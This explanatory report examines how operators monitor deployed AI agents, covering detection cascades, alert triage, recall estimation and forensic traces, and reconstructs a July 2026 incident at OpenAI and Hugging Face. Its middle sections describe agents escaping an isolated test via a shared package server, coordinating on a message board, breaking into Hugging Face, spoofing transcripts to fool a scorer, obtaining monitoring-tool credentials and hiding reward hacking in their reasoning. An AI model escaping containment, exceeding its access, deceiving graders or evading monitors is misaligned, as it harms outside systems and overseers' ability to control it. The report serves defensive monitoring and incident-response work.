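The random 5% sample helps OpenAI estimate the probes' recall, because each bad run the reviewer finds in it represents about 20 that the probes missed. The sample catches few additional bad runs itself. If the probes catch 90% of them, it raises the share that reaches the reviewer to only 90.5%. Diario TI reports that OpenAI adds the sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

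This would be expensive in the example fleet. Probes that flagged 1% of runs would send 1,000 runs a day to the reviewer, and the random sample would add 4,950. At the price assumed earlier for a larger model, reading the flagged runs would cost $375 a day and reading the sample would cost about $1,860.

The sample would also be too small to measure the rarest harm reliably. Of the 36 or so bad runs a year that probes with 90% recall would miss, it would contain fewer than two on average, and none in about one year in six. It would be much better for measuring common faults. If 100 runs a day involved cheating on a test, for instance, the sample would contain about 180 missed cases a year. In either case, the estimate would leave out any run that both the probes and the reviewer missed.

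OpenAI has reported one success on live traffic. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an isolated environment by using DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation. The incident is good evidence that monitors can bring an escape to a person's attention quickly, but it doesn't show how many other escapes the monitors missed.

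The various time limits are easy to confuse because they start at different moments:

| Described in | What has to happen | Time limit | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The monitor reviews a session | 30 minutes | The session ends |
| August | Staff receive a notification | 30 minutes (goal) | A monitor surfaces the activity |
| August | Staff clear the flag or pause the work | 30 minutes | Staff receive the page |
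| October | The reviewer checks a running agent again | 30 minutes at most (planned) | The previous check ends |
| October | Staff receive a high-priority alert | Typically 15 minutes | The system raises the initial alert |

Under the March system, a harmful action in the first minute of an eight-hour session could have gone unreviewed for eight and a half hours. If OpenAI meets the later limits, the same action should lead to a decision within about 75 minutes, plus the time the models need to read and investigate. An agent can still do a lot of damage in 75 minutes, so for the fastest harms the operator has to rely on automatic pauses and isolation.

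Monitoring coverage also grew. According to Diario TI, by late October OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time. It also monitored most workloads for a wider group of models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. That scope is slightly narrower than the August goal, because the company treats research and internal deployment as separate stages.

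NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases from customers' use to its own reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This arrangement protects customers' privacy but leaves any investigation up to them, and a small company may have nobody on duty to receive the alert.

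### A cascade with published cost and error figures

NDTV Profit's account of OpenAI's cascade does not report how much computation it uses or its false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report both for the cascade they built to protect Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. In the most efficient version, a probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, and a separate classifier examines only the suspicious exchanges. This version used one-fortieth of the computation needed by a single classifier that examines every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

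Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so false positives made up no more than 0.05% of traffic. The probe takes little extra compute because it only reads internal activity that the model computes anyway. An operator who rents a model through an outside provider usually can't read that activity and would need to pay for a separate first stage.

The 0.05% rate also applies to single exchanges. If 25 of the 50 events in a fleet run were model calls and errors were independent, the cascade would wrongly flag about 1.2% of runs, or 1,240 a day. Errors within one run probably cluster, which would lower that number. A chat service can tolerate such a rate because a false positive means one refused answer and takes no analyst's time. If an operator sent all those flags to human reviewers, the reviewers would have roughly the same workload as with the example detector.

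### Summaries of summaries

Some misuse is visible only across many runs. One request to open a web page and click on an advertisement looks harmless, but 10,000 such requests from the same customer may come from a click farm, which generates fake advertising traffic. A cascade that judges each run separately could pass them all.

Anthropic's *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) describes a method for this problem, developed for Claude's use of a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model first summarises each interaction. A model then combines those summaries into a summary of the overall pattern of use, and people review the patterns that look harmful. Because the result is a description rather than a score for one known kind of harm, a reviewer may notice misuse that nobody had anticipated.

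Suppose one customer of the example fleet makes 1,000 runs. The full records total 125 million tokens, but at 300 tokens per summary, the second step has only 300,000 to read. The first step still has to read everything, so reading the fleet's records would cost at least $475 a day, the figure calculated earlier for the cheapest model. The summaries instead save time for the people who review the results.

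The second step can use only what the first one kept. If an agent sends a $40 refund to a thief's account, the first step might summarize this as "the agent refunded a customer's order". A hundred such summaries would look like ordinary customer service, even if all the money went to the same account. Telling the first model to keep account numbers would fix this case, but this approach requires someone to know in advance which details matter. Operators can guard against such losses by storing the trace identifier with each summary, so that an investigator can return to the full record for as long as it exists.

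OpenAI's cascade also has a stage that compares reports across cases to find recurring patterns. It works from cases that earlier stages have flagged, so it would probably miss a click farm whose runs each looked normal. Summarising every run is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't depend on any single run looking suspicious.

### How much the monitors miss

In March, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor missed in open-ended traffic. Employee reports provided one partial check. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, as well as cases that nobody had reported.

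The value of this check depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK doesn't give. If the monitor caught all of ten reported cases, its recall on such cases could still be as low as 74% (the 95% lower confidence limit). If it caught all of 100, the limit would be 97%. But employees report only the behaviour they notice, which is probably also easy for the monitor to detect. The comparison would not include a quiet theft that both missed.

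Planting bad runs is a better way to measure recall, because the operator knows how many there are. OpenAI's monitor performed perfectly on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, although the company said the test was in several ways easier than real use. The October post lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. Planted runs measure recall only for the kinds of harm the testers thought of. Audits of ordinary traffic can find other kinds, but need many more runs when harm is rare.

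A monitor's recall may also change as models learn. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI had seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their training rewards while writing reasoning that hid this. If training penalised every run that a monitor flagged, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing the same behaviour. When a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. This removes one incentive to hide, but it sometimes rewards the behaviour that the monitor detected.

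A fall in alerts after a model update could mean that the new model behaves better or that its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI tests how much a model's reasoning reveals, which it calls monitorability, during training and before deployment. Alerts can also stop because an agent has interfered with the monitor. Two OpenAI agents did this during coding tasks in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

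Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which figures to publish about their own systems, and both have a commercial interest in appearing careful. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have raised an alert well before the July intrusion reached Hugging Face, but Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. An outsider would need the alert log to confirm the alert counts and a random sample of unflagged traces to estimate recall. Those traces contain confidential work, and companies are much less likely to share them than the log.

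OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has limits. This is reasonable because a fixed test can have a known number of bad cases but may not resemble real work, while monitoring covers real work but nobody knows how many bad cases that work contains.

### What practitioners told NIST

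OpenAI can use its own best models to watch its agents, which most operators can't do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a broader view in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4), which draws on three workshops it held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts from companies and universities attended, as did specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The attendees included model developers, computing providers, companies that deploy AI and independent evaluators.

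The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They began with 23 that described monitoring in real use or proposed ways to measure deployed systems, then followed their citations and added material participants recommended. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into themes.

The resulting list of problems includes logging across distributed infrastructure. A small example is that an agent and an MCP server produce two unconnected traces by default. In a large company, the model's calls, the tool results and the network traffic may be stored in three systems owned by three teams. OpenAI's investigators can compare a transcript with network logs only because the company collects both and gives the monitor access. An operator that buys its model from one company and its tools from another may have neither the records nor the right to request them.

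Staffing is another constraint. Rao and colleagues say it is hard to scale up systems quickly and to hire staff who are ready to work with AI. They count these resource requirements among five groups of problems that affect every kind of monitoring. The other four are a lack of trusted methods and tools, poor visibility, the pace of change, and organisations' incentives and culture. More staff would not solve all of these, since a company with twice as many analysts could still have no tested way to tell whether an agent's unusual behaviour was harmful.

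Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents. How to balance automated monitoring with human checks and how often to monitor were still open questions. These gaps matter most when an anomaly appears, because an operator without an agreed procedure may detect that an agent has started to use a new tool but have no basis for deciding whether to stop it, watch it or ignore it. OpenAI's pause rule is one answer, but it is costly for a business whose agents serve customers around the clock.

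The NIST report identifies problems but doesn't measure how common or severe they are. People who attend a workshop on monitoring are also likely to care about it more than most operators do. The workshops took place before OpenAI's five-month monitoring period began, so the participants may have had much less experience of running agents on that scale. Still, their complaints help balance the operators' reports, because companies are more likely to publish an account of a monitor that works than of one they abandoned.

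### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

Security analysts have dealt with too many alerts for much longer than operators of AI agents have. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied analysts' views of the problem in *99% False Positives*, a paper presented at the 2022 USENIX Security conference. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks.

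The practitioners confirmed that their tools raised very many false positives. But when the researchers asked what these were, most turned out to be "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detected behaviour with a legitimate explanation in that organisation. For example, an administrator who scans the company's network for weaknesses will set off an alarm for network scanning. The sample is too small to establish how common benign triggers are across the industry, and the 99% in the study's title isn't a measured rate. The study is much stronger evidence that analysts use "false positive" to mean both benign triggers and mistaken detections.

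The same distinction applies to OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts. When an employee deliberately provoked an agent into misbehaving and the monitor flagged it, the monitor worked as intended, but there was nothing to contain. Suppose 700 of the alerts came from such tests, 200 from real misbehaviour and 100 from sessions that the monitor misread. Precision is 90% if the tests count as correct detections, which describes how well the monitor recognises bad behaviour. It is 20% if only alerts that needed action count, which is closer to what an analyst experiences.

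The two problems also need different remedies. A better detector can reduce the number of misread sessions, but it will flag an authorised security test at least as reliably as a real attack. An analyst or program can dismiss the test only by knowing who authorised it and what it was allowed to do. In the date-fixing run, that information is in event 5, the permission check. The investigating agent in OpenAI's cascade looks up the purpose of an evaluation for the same reason.

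Alahmadi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their interviews about what makes an alarm useful. Analysts wanted alarms to be reliable and to come with an explanation of why they had gone off and enough context to judge them. An anomaly score of 0.93 provides neither explanation nor context. A language model's written explanation is more helpful if it cites the events it relies on, because an analyst can then check those events without reading the rest of the run.

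Many operators suppress alerts that have benign causes. If the same nightly test raises the same alert 30 times, someone will write a rule to hide it. The rule saves time, but it also hides a real attack that resembles the test. A rule limited to a specific agent, target and set of permitted hours is safer than one that hides all alerts from a test environment, though it takes more work to maintain.

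Even without a suppression rule, a legitimate explanation can lead people to close an alert too soon. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion were taking a cybersecurity test, so breaking into computers was part of their assigned work. Someone reading an accurate alert about an attack could therefore assume it was part of the test, even when the agents were attacking a system outside it.

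## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent has to find and use a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server they all shared. They began leaving notes for one another on the server, and the notes grew into a message board. In July they used the server to reach the internet and then Hugging Face.

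### Four signals at OpenAI

The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes four occasions before the link with Hugging Face emerged when staff or a monitoring tool noticed something wrong:

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a port sweep | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, which continues |
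| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of Artifactory the night before | Responders take the server offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual calls to identity services | Responders stop the evaluation and find the link with Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June was fast and accurate. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory only the evening before. Responders traced the port sweep that triggered the alert (a search across a network for machines that will accept a connection) to a specific evaluation. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The scan may have looked harmless, but the message board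 was not part of the test.

The next alert came eight days later, and only because the agents' traffic had brought the server down. This time responders found that someone had administrator-level control of Artifactory. Preserving the storage before rebuilding the server probably saved a lot of evidence, since OpenAI could later date the first file that agents wrote there to 20 April and the first message to 12 May. The June responders had found the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about it or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Early the next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and by the afternoon they had a new message board.

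OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. That alert came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, and in that time the agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no tampering with the tool, but a slower response would have given the agents more time to interfere with the records investigators needed.

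Comparing records from OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents used. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

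### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry. The company found the intrusion by correlating several of these signals.

Correlating signals works for the same reason as a cascade. Suppose that one machine in 100,000 is compromised, and that each of three sensors flags half of the compromised machines and 1% of the harmless ones. About one in 2,000 alerts from a single sensor is real. If all three sensors flag the same machine and their errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that it is compromised. Hugging Face hasn't said how many signals it combined or how independent they were. An unusual but legitimate job can set off several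 sensors at once, which is a particular problem for a company whose customers run their own code and agents on its systems.

Hugging Face detected the attack but did not respond immediately. Miggo, a security company, writes that Hugging Face's tools combined the ambiguous signals correctly, but that the resulting alert wasn't rated severe enough to page the on-call team. Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, based on a briefing he hosted for several hundred security leaders, also lists alerts "at wrong criticality level" among the difficulties, along with signals that defenders couldn't distinguish from noise.

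Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A summary of it by noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, agrees with the earlier July disclosure that the severity was too low but differs on correlation. It says that several security tools produced signals that nobody put together while the attack was under way. The disclosure credits correlation with finding the intrusion but doesn't say when the signals were correlated, so both accounts could be right if this happened late.

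After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week", which supports the accounts of a paging failure. The busiest day of the attack, 11 July, was a Saturday. The agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine early that morning, and their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, after the security team had cut off their network access. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much of the 58 hours a page would have saved.

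The agents' behaviour also made the severity hard to judge. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of their actions failed. Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who wrote the timeline, told the magazine that whenever the agent made a destructive call to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the action. Those calls therefore caused no visible damage for a detector to pick up.

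### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

After the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done and which credentials they had taken. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary at length. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The daily counts, as noze gives them, were very uneven:

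| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

Much of this record came from a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken over a container (a self-contained software environment) that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running to test code, and they used it as a base for the whole campaign. While expelling the agents from its own systems, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs the agents had left on that machine. Investigators then matched the actions in those logs with entries in Hugging Face's logs from its data-processing machines and programming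 interface.

Without the outside logs, the reconstruction would have been much less complete. Most of the 3,779 actions on 9 July took place before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the company's own logs probably contain few of them. The total is a minimum, because investigators recovered only some of the outside logs. Attackers can alter or delete logs on a machine they control, and these attackers spent part of their last day cleaning up.

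Investigators can also use the outside logs to correct the dates. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full control of the Modal container from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI puts its "first confirmed" case of such control at 11:34. The companies may have used different definitions, or OpenAI's records may have missed the earlier commands. An investigator with only one set of records could misdate that step by about seven and a half hours.

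Clustering groups similar or related records so that a reader can assess them together. If an agent tries the same command with 20 different passwords, one cluster could hold all 20 attempts. Evron says that the agents tended to repeat whatever had worked, which would produce such clusters. But Hugging Face's summary doesn't give its rule for grouping actions. A loose rule could hide the single successful attempt among 19 failures, while a strict one would leave too many clusters to read.

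The average cluster held 2.8 actions. At 12 alerts an hour, the rate assumed earlier, a person would need about 1,470 hours to review the actions one by one and 523 hours to review the clusters. The actions were far less repetitive than the traces that Mint sorted for Alibaba, but the comparison is rough because a trace contains many actions and the clustering rule is unknown.

Hugging Face therefore gave the whole action log to its own agents. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It has published no error rate for the analysis, and noze noted at the time that no outside forensic examination had confirmed the timeline.

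Some of the log was also unreadable at first because the attackers had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, and investigators found the rest by reproducing the attackers' key. No records had been deleted, but a filter that looked for passwords or tokens in plain text would have missed three-quarters of the secrets.

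Evron also mentions that the traces contained large amounts of "hallucinated" output, meaning claims that the attacking model had made up, and that defenders spent a lot of time on it. When an agent states that it has copied a database, an investigator still has to check network logs to find out whether any data moved. Hugging Face used its network logs to rule out bulk copying from one internal database.

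### Why hosted models refused the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Noze and Evron identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

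Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident, since they may not have time during one.

A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic gives little assurance that a model will accept attack logs. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade refused 0.05% of production traffic, but most of that traffic is unrelated to hacking, whereas nearly every part of an attack log resembles the text these systems are built to block. An operator that relies on a hosted model to triage security alerts could face the same refusals during an attack, once the telemetry starts to contain real attack commands.

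### How METR's reviewers read 70,000 messages

OpenAI had a much larger record of its side of the incident and let outsiders examine part of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

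On 8 July OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of them had found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers received a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

Nobody could have read all this in six days. At one message a minute, a person would need 1,167 hours to read the board alone, and the transcripts were far longer. The reviewers delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model access for the work. At the $3 per million tokens assumed earlier, that would buy about 133 billion tokens, roughly what the example fleet records in nearly 11 days.

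Programs sorted the messages into categories so that the reviewers could chart what the agents were working on each hour. The classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories. To estimate how widely a single coordinating agent had handed out work, the reviewers took a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments from it, directly or through others. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. That range is precise enough to show that the coordinator mattered, and sampling required far less reading than a full count.

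The reviewers did not catch some mistakes until late in the investigation. They thought "PHASEONE", which appears often in the messages, was a phase of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had also noticed gaps in the data, and on that visit OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts, which still lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Had the investigation ended after the two days originally planned, the reviewers would have relied on less complete records and misinterpreted at least one term.

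The transcripts were not fully trustworthy. Agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful "spoofing", in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases that METR saw were small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but its statement comes from a discussion of training and may refer to different runs from METR's findings. An intact log can also mislead if it records a command that the agent only pretended to run.

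METR and Hugging Face also explain the attack differently. Hugging Face, working mainly from the agents' actions, concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR had access to their reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they already had a way to produce the required answers. They thought the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR's explanation has better evidence, because the theft of files alone is consistent with either motive. But the reasoning doesn't completely settle the matter, since OpenAI had it too and still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions.

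METR's investigation was independent only within limits. OpenAI chose what data to supply and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the scope, so METR's report can't confirm OpenAI's account of why its staff responded as they did.

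### Three explanations for the delay

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's remark that language-model agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". This clearly applies to reconstructing the intrusion, but less well to the original failure to stop the agents. Responders at OpenAI had traced the port sweep to its source, and a few days later the volume of traffic took down a server, which helped expose the agents. At Hugging Face, noise probably contributed to the low severity rating, but the triage program did find the signals.

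Volume could have mattered more if OpenAI's security staff were handling many other alerts on 27 June. Dismissing this one would be an understandable result of overload if they received hundreds of port-sweep alerts a month from hacking tests, but harder to excuse if they received two. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts they were handling or published that week's alert queue.

**Missing coverage** best explains the period from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour weren't active in the tests where the intrusion began, and the whole intrusion took place between the alerts of 5 and 19 July. The agents' actions and reasoning were recorded, and METR could later read them, but no monitor was checking them as they came in.

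Monitoring coverage may have had other gaps. A Reuters story, carried by Republic World as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, cites one unnamed person who said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. Reuters couldn't link this to the July attack. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them when asked.

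**People or programs misjudged some alerts.** People saw the earlier signals, so missing coverage wasn't the problem there. In May a team saw disallowed internet access, and in June responders found the message board and let the run continue. In July different responders repaired the server, but their leaders didn't learn what the board meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. At Hugging Face the misjudgement was in the alert's rating, which kept it from paging a person who might have judged it correctly.

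OpenAI therefore didn't fix the problem before 8 July because of a misjudgement, and it didn't notice the intrusion afterwards because its monitoring coverage was incomplete. A better decision on 27 June would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Stopping that run alone would have achieved little, since OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July and the agents in the next set of runs found another way out. To make a difference, the decision would have had to lead someone to ask why supposedly isolated agents could talk to each other. An earlier fix might have helped, because the model behind most of the attack had been trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available.

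The incident shows that trained staff can investigate an accurate alert, find the cause and still leave the agents running, but not how often this happens or whether misjudged alerts cause more harm across the industry than missing monitors do. The case is also unusual, which makes it hard to generalise from. Hundreds of agents produced a lot of conspicuous activity, the victim had good security tools and chose to publish, and the developer had kept the transcripts. An incident in which one agent quietly stole a file and nobody kept the records would be much less likely to be reported.

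### Would the present monitor have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, because agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine and discussed their plans openly in the meantime.

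The number of agents makes the claim easier to believe. METR found that more than 50 had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent, and its errors were independent, it would have a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50. A weak monitor could therefore have caught this incident in time. But that would be poor evidence that it could catch an agent acting alone, which it would still have only a 10% chance of flagging.

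The report doesn't give the monitor's false-alert rate or identify the event that would have triggered the page. It also doesn't say whether OpenAI ran the monitor on the stored transcripts or inferred what it would have done. In a related review of millions of past runs, OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve recall of the behaviour seen in this incident. If it also tuned this monitor on what it learned from the incident, a test on the same incident would overstate how well the monitor detects new kinds of behaviour.

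False alerts matter here because a page that staff can't clear within 30 minutes now leads to a pause. Suppose OpenAI had run 20,000 agents, the smallest number that fits METR's "tens of thousands", and that only the 1,200 on the message board were misbehaving. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 1,080 misbehaving agents and 188 harmless ones, a precision of 85%. In a week when all 20,000 agents were harmless, the same monitor would produce 200 alerts, all of them false. After a few such weeks, staff might treat a real page much as they treated the port sweep.

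OpenAI makes a similar claim about the filters it had switched off for the test, which normally block dangerous hacking requests from its customers. It says they would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. But the test consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would probably also have flagged an agent that solved its task as intended. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have picked out the agents that left the test environment. Another program, which reviews risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. It may be better at distinguishing those agents from ones that solved their tasks as intended, but OpenAI doesn't report how many permitted actions it would also have flagged.

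The escape that OpenAI's monitors caught in September is better evidence than any of these claims, because the monitors raised the alert while the escape was happening. OpenAI could strengthen the retrospective claim by running the present monitor, without further tuning, on every stored evaluation run from May to July, including those unrelated to the message board, and publishing how many times it would have paged someone each day. It probably still has the records to do this.

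## Forensic examinations of the traces agents leave

Hugging Face and OpenAI could reconstruct the July intrusion because many of the records had survived. When an agent on someone's own computer causes harm, an investigator may have only the files that the software happened to leave on the disk.

### What OpenClaw stores

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that takes instructions through apps such as Telegram and can run shell commands, control a browser, send email and carry out scheduled tasks. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (April 2026), Gruber and Hilgert examined what an investigator could recover from it. To their knowledge, this is the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

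The researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and read its source code to find where it might store data. They carried out one action at a time, such as setting up the agent or sending it a message, and saved a copy of the disk after each. Comparing each copy with the one before showed which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining files against what they had typed. Investigators can use the resulting catalogue in real cases, although OpenClaw's code was changing quickly and later versions may store data elsewhere.

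| Question | Where to look | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent allowed to do? | The settings file and its backups | Backups give only an approximate history |
| What did it know? | Notes and memory files in its workspace | The files may have changed since the incident |
| Who asked for what? | Session transcripts | Sender details depend on the messaging app |
| What did it do? | Session transcripts and runtime logs | OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs |
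| Did it act without a request? | The task schedule and the history of each task | Some reminders are in a separate file of periodic duties |
| Did it delegate work? | Session transcripts and a register of sub-agents | By default, register entries expire after 60 minutes |

Gruber and Hilgert call session transcripts the "single richest forensic artifact" in OpenClaw. Each transcript contains the user's messages, every tool call with its arguments, every result, and whatever reasoning the model's provider supplied. Each entry includes its own identifier and its parent's, so an investigator can put the entries in order. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from the index but leaves the file on the disk.

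Runtime logs are much easier to lose. OpenClaw writes them to a temporary directory, usually one file a day, and a hard-coded rule deletes any file older than 24 hours. The cleanup runs only when the logging system starts or its settings change. Old logs can therefore survive for days if nobody restarts the agent, then disappear when the owner restarts it to fix a problem.

### An investigator arrives on day three

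Suppose OpenClaw emails a confidential contract to a stranger on Monday afternoon. On Tuesday the owner deletes the session and tightens the agent's permissions. At 9:00 on Wednesday she restarts the agent, and an investigator arrives an hour later.

The restart has deleted Monday's log. If OpenClaw measures a file's age from its last entry, that file was about 33 hours old. A copy made before the restart would have preserved it. The investigator can still establish:

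- what the owner asked for and when, from the renamed transcript
- which tool the agent used, the recipient and attachment it specified, and the result
- what the agent had read through its tools, including any hidden instructions on a web page
- roughly what permissions it had on Monday, from a backup of the settings file
- whether a scheduled task started the session.

The investigator can't recover the exact input that the model received before it sent the email, because OpenClaw never stores it. The deleted log might have listed the tools available to the model at the time. The investigator could also have checked the transcript against the log, since both record tool calls under the same identifiers. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript.

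It is harder to establish why the agent sent the contract. Gruber and Hilgert say that an investigator can often follow the chain from a request through the reasoning to a tool call. But in *FALC*, a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) judge that established techniques are good enough to reconstruct an AI system's actions, but that linking those actions to user input requires new ones.

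The two papers probably differ on how strong a link has to be. If the agent read a web page with an instruction to forward the contract and then forwarded it, the order of events makes the cause fairly obvious but doesn't prove it. Repeating the run might not prove it either, because in Gruber and Hilgert's experiments the same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes changed the file of periodic duties.

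Investigators may find much less evidence from other agents. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier examination of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that recovered no structured records of tool calls and no reasoning. When local files are missing, Staeves and colleagues suggest looking for the provider's usage and billing records. These might show when someone used the model, but probably not what the agent sent.

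The OpenClaw study covers one operating system and only files on disk, not memory or network traffic. Gruber and Hilgert didn't test how long the files last in everyday use.

### What an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues group the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. Without them, an investigator can't establish what the agent was responding to. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. From public information, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the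 email, the intermediate prompts, and Copilot's outputs and reasoning.

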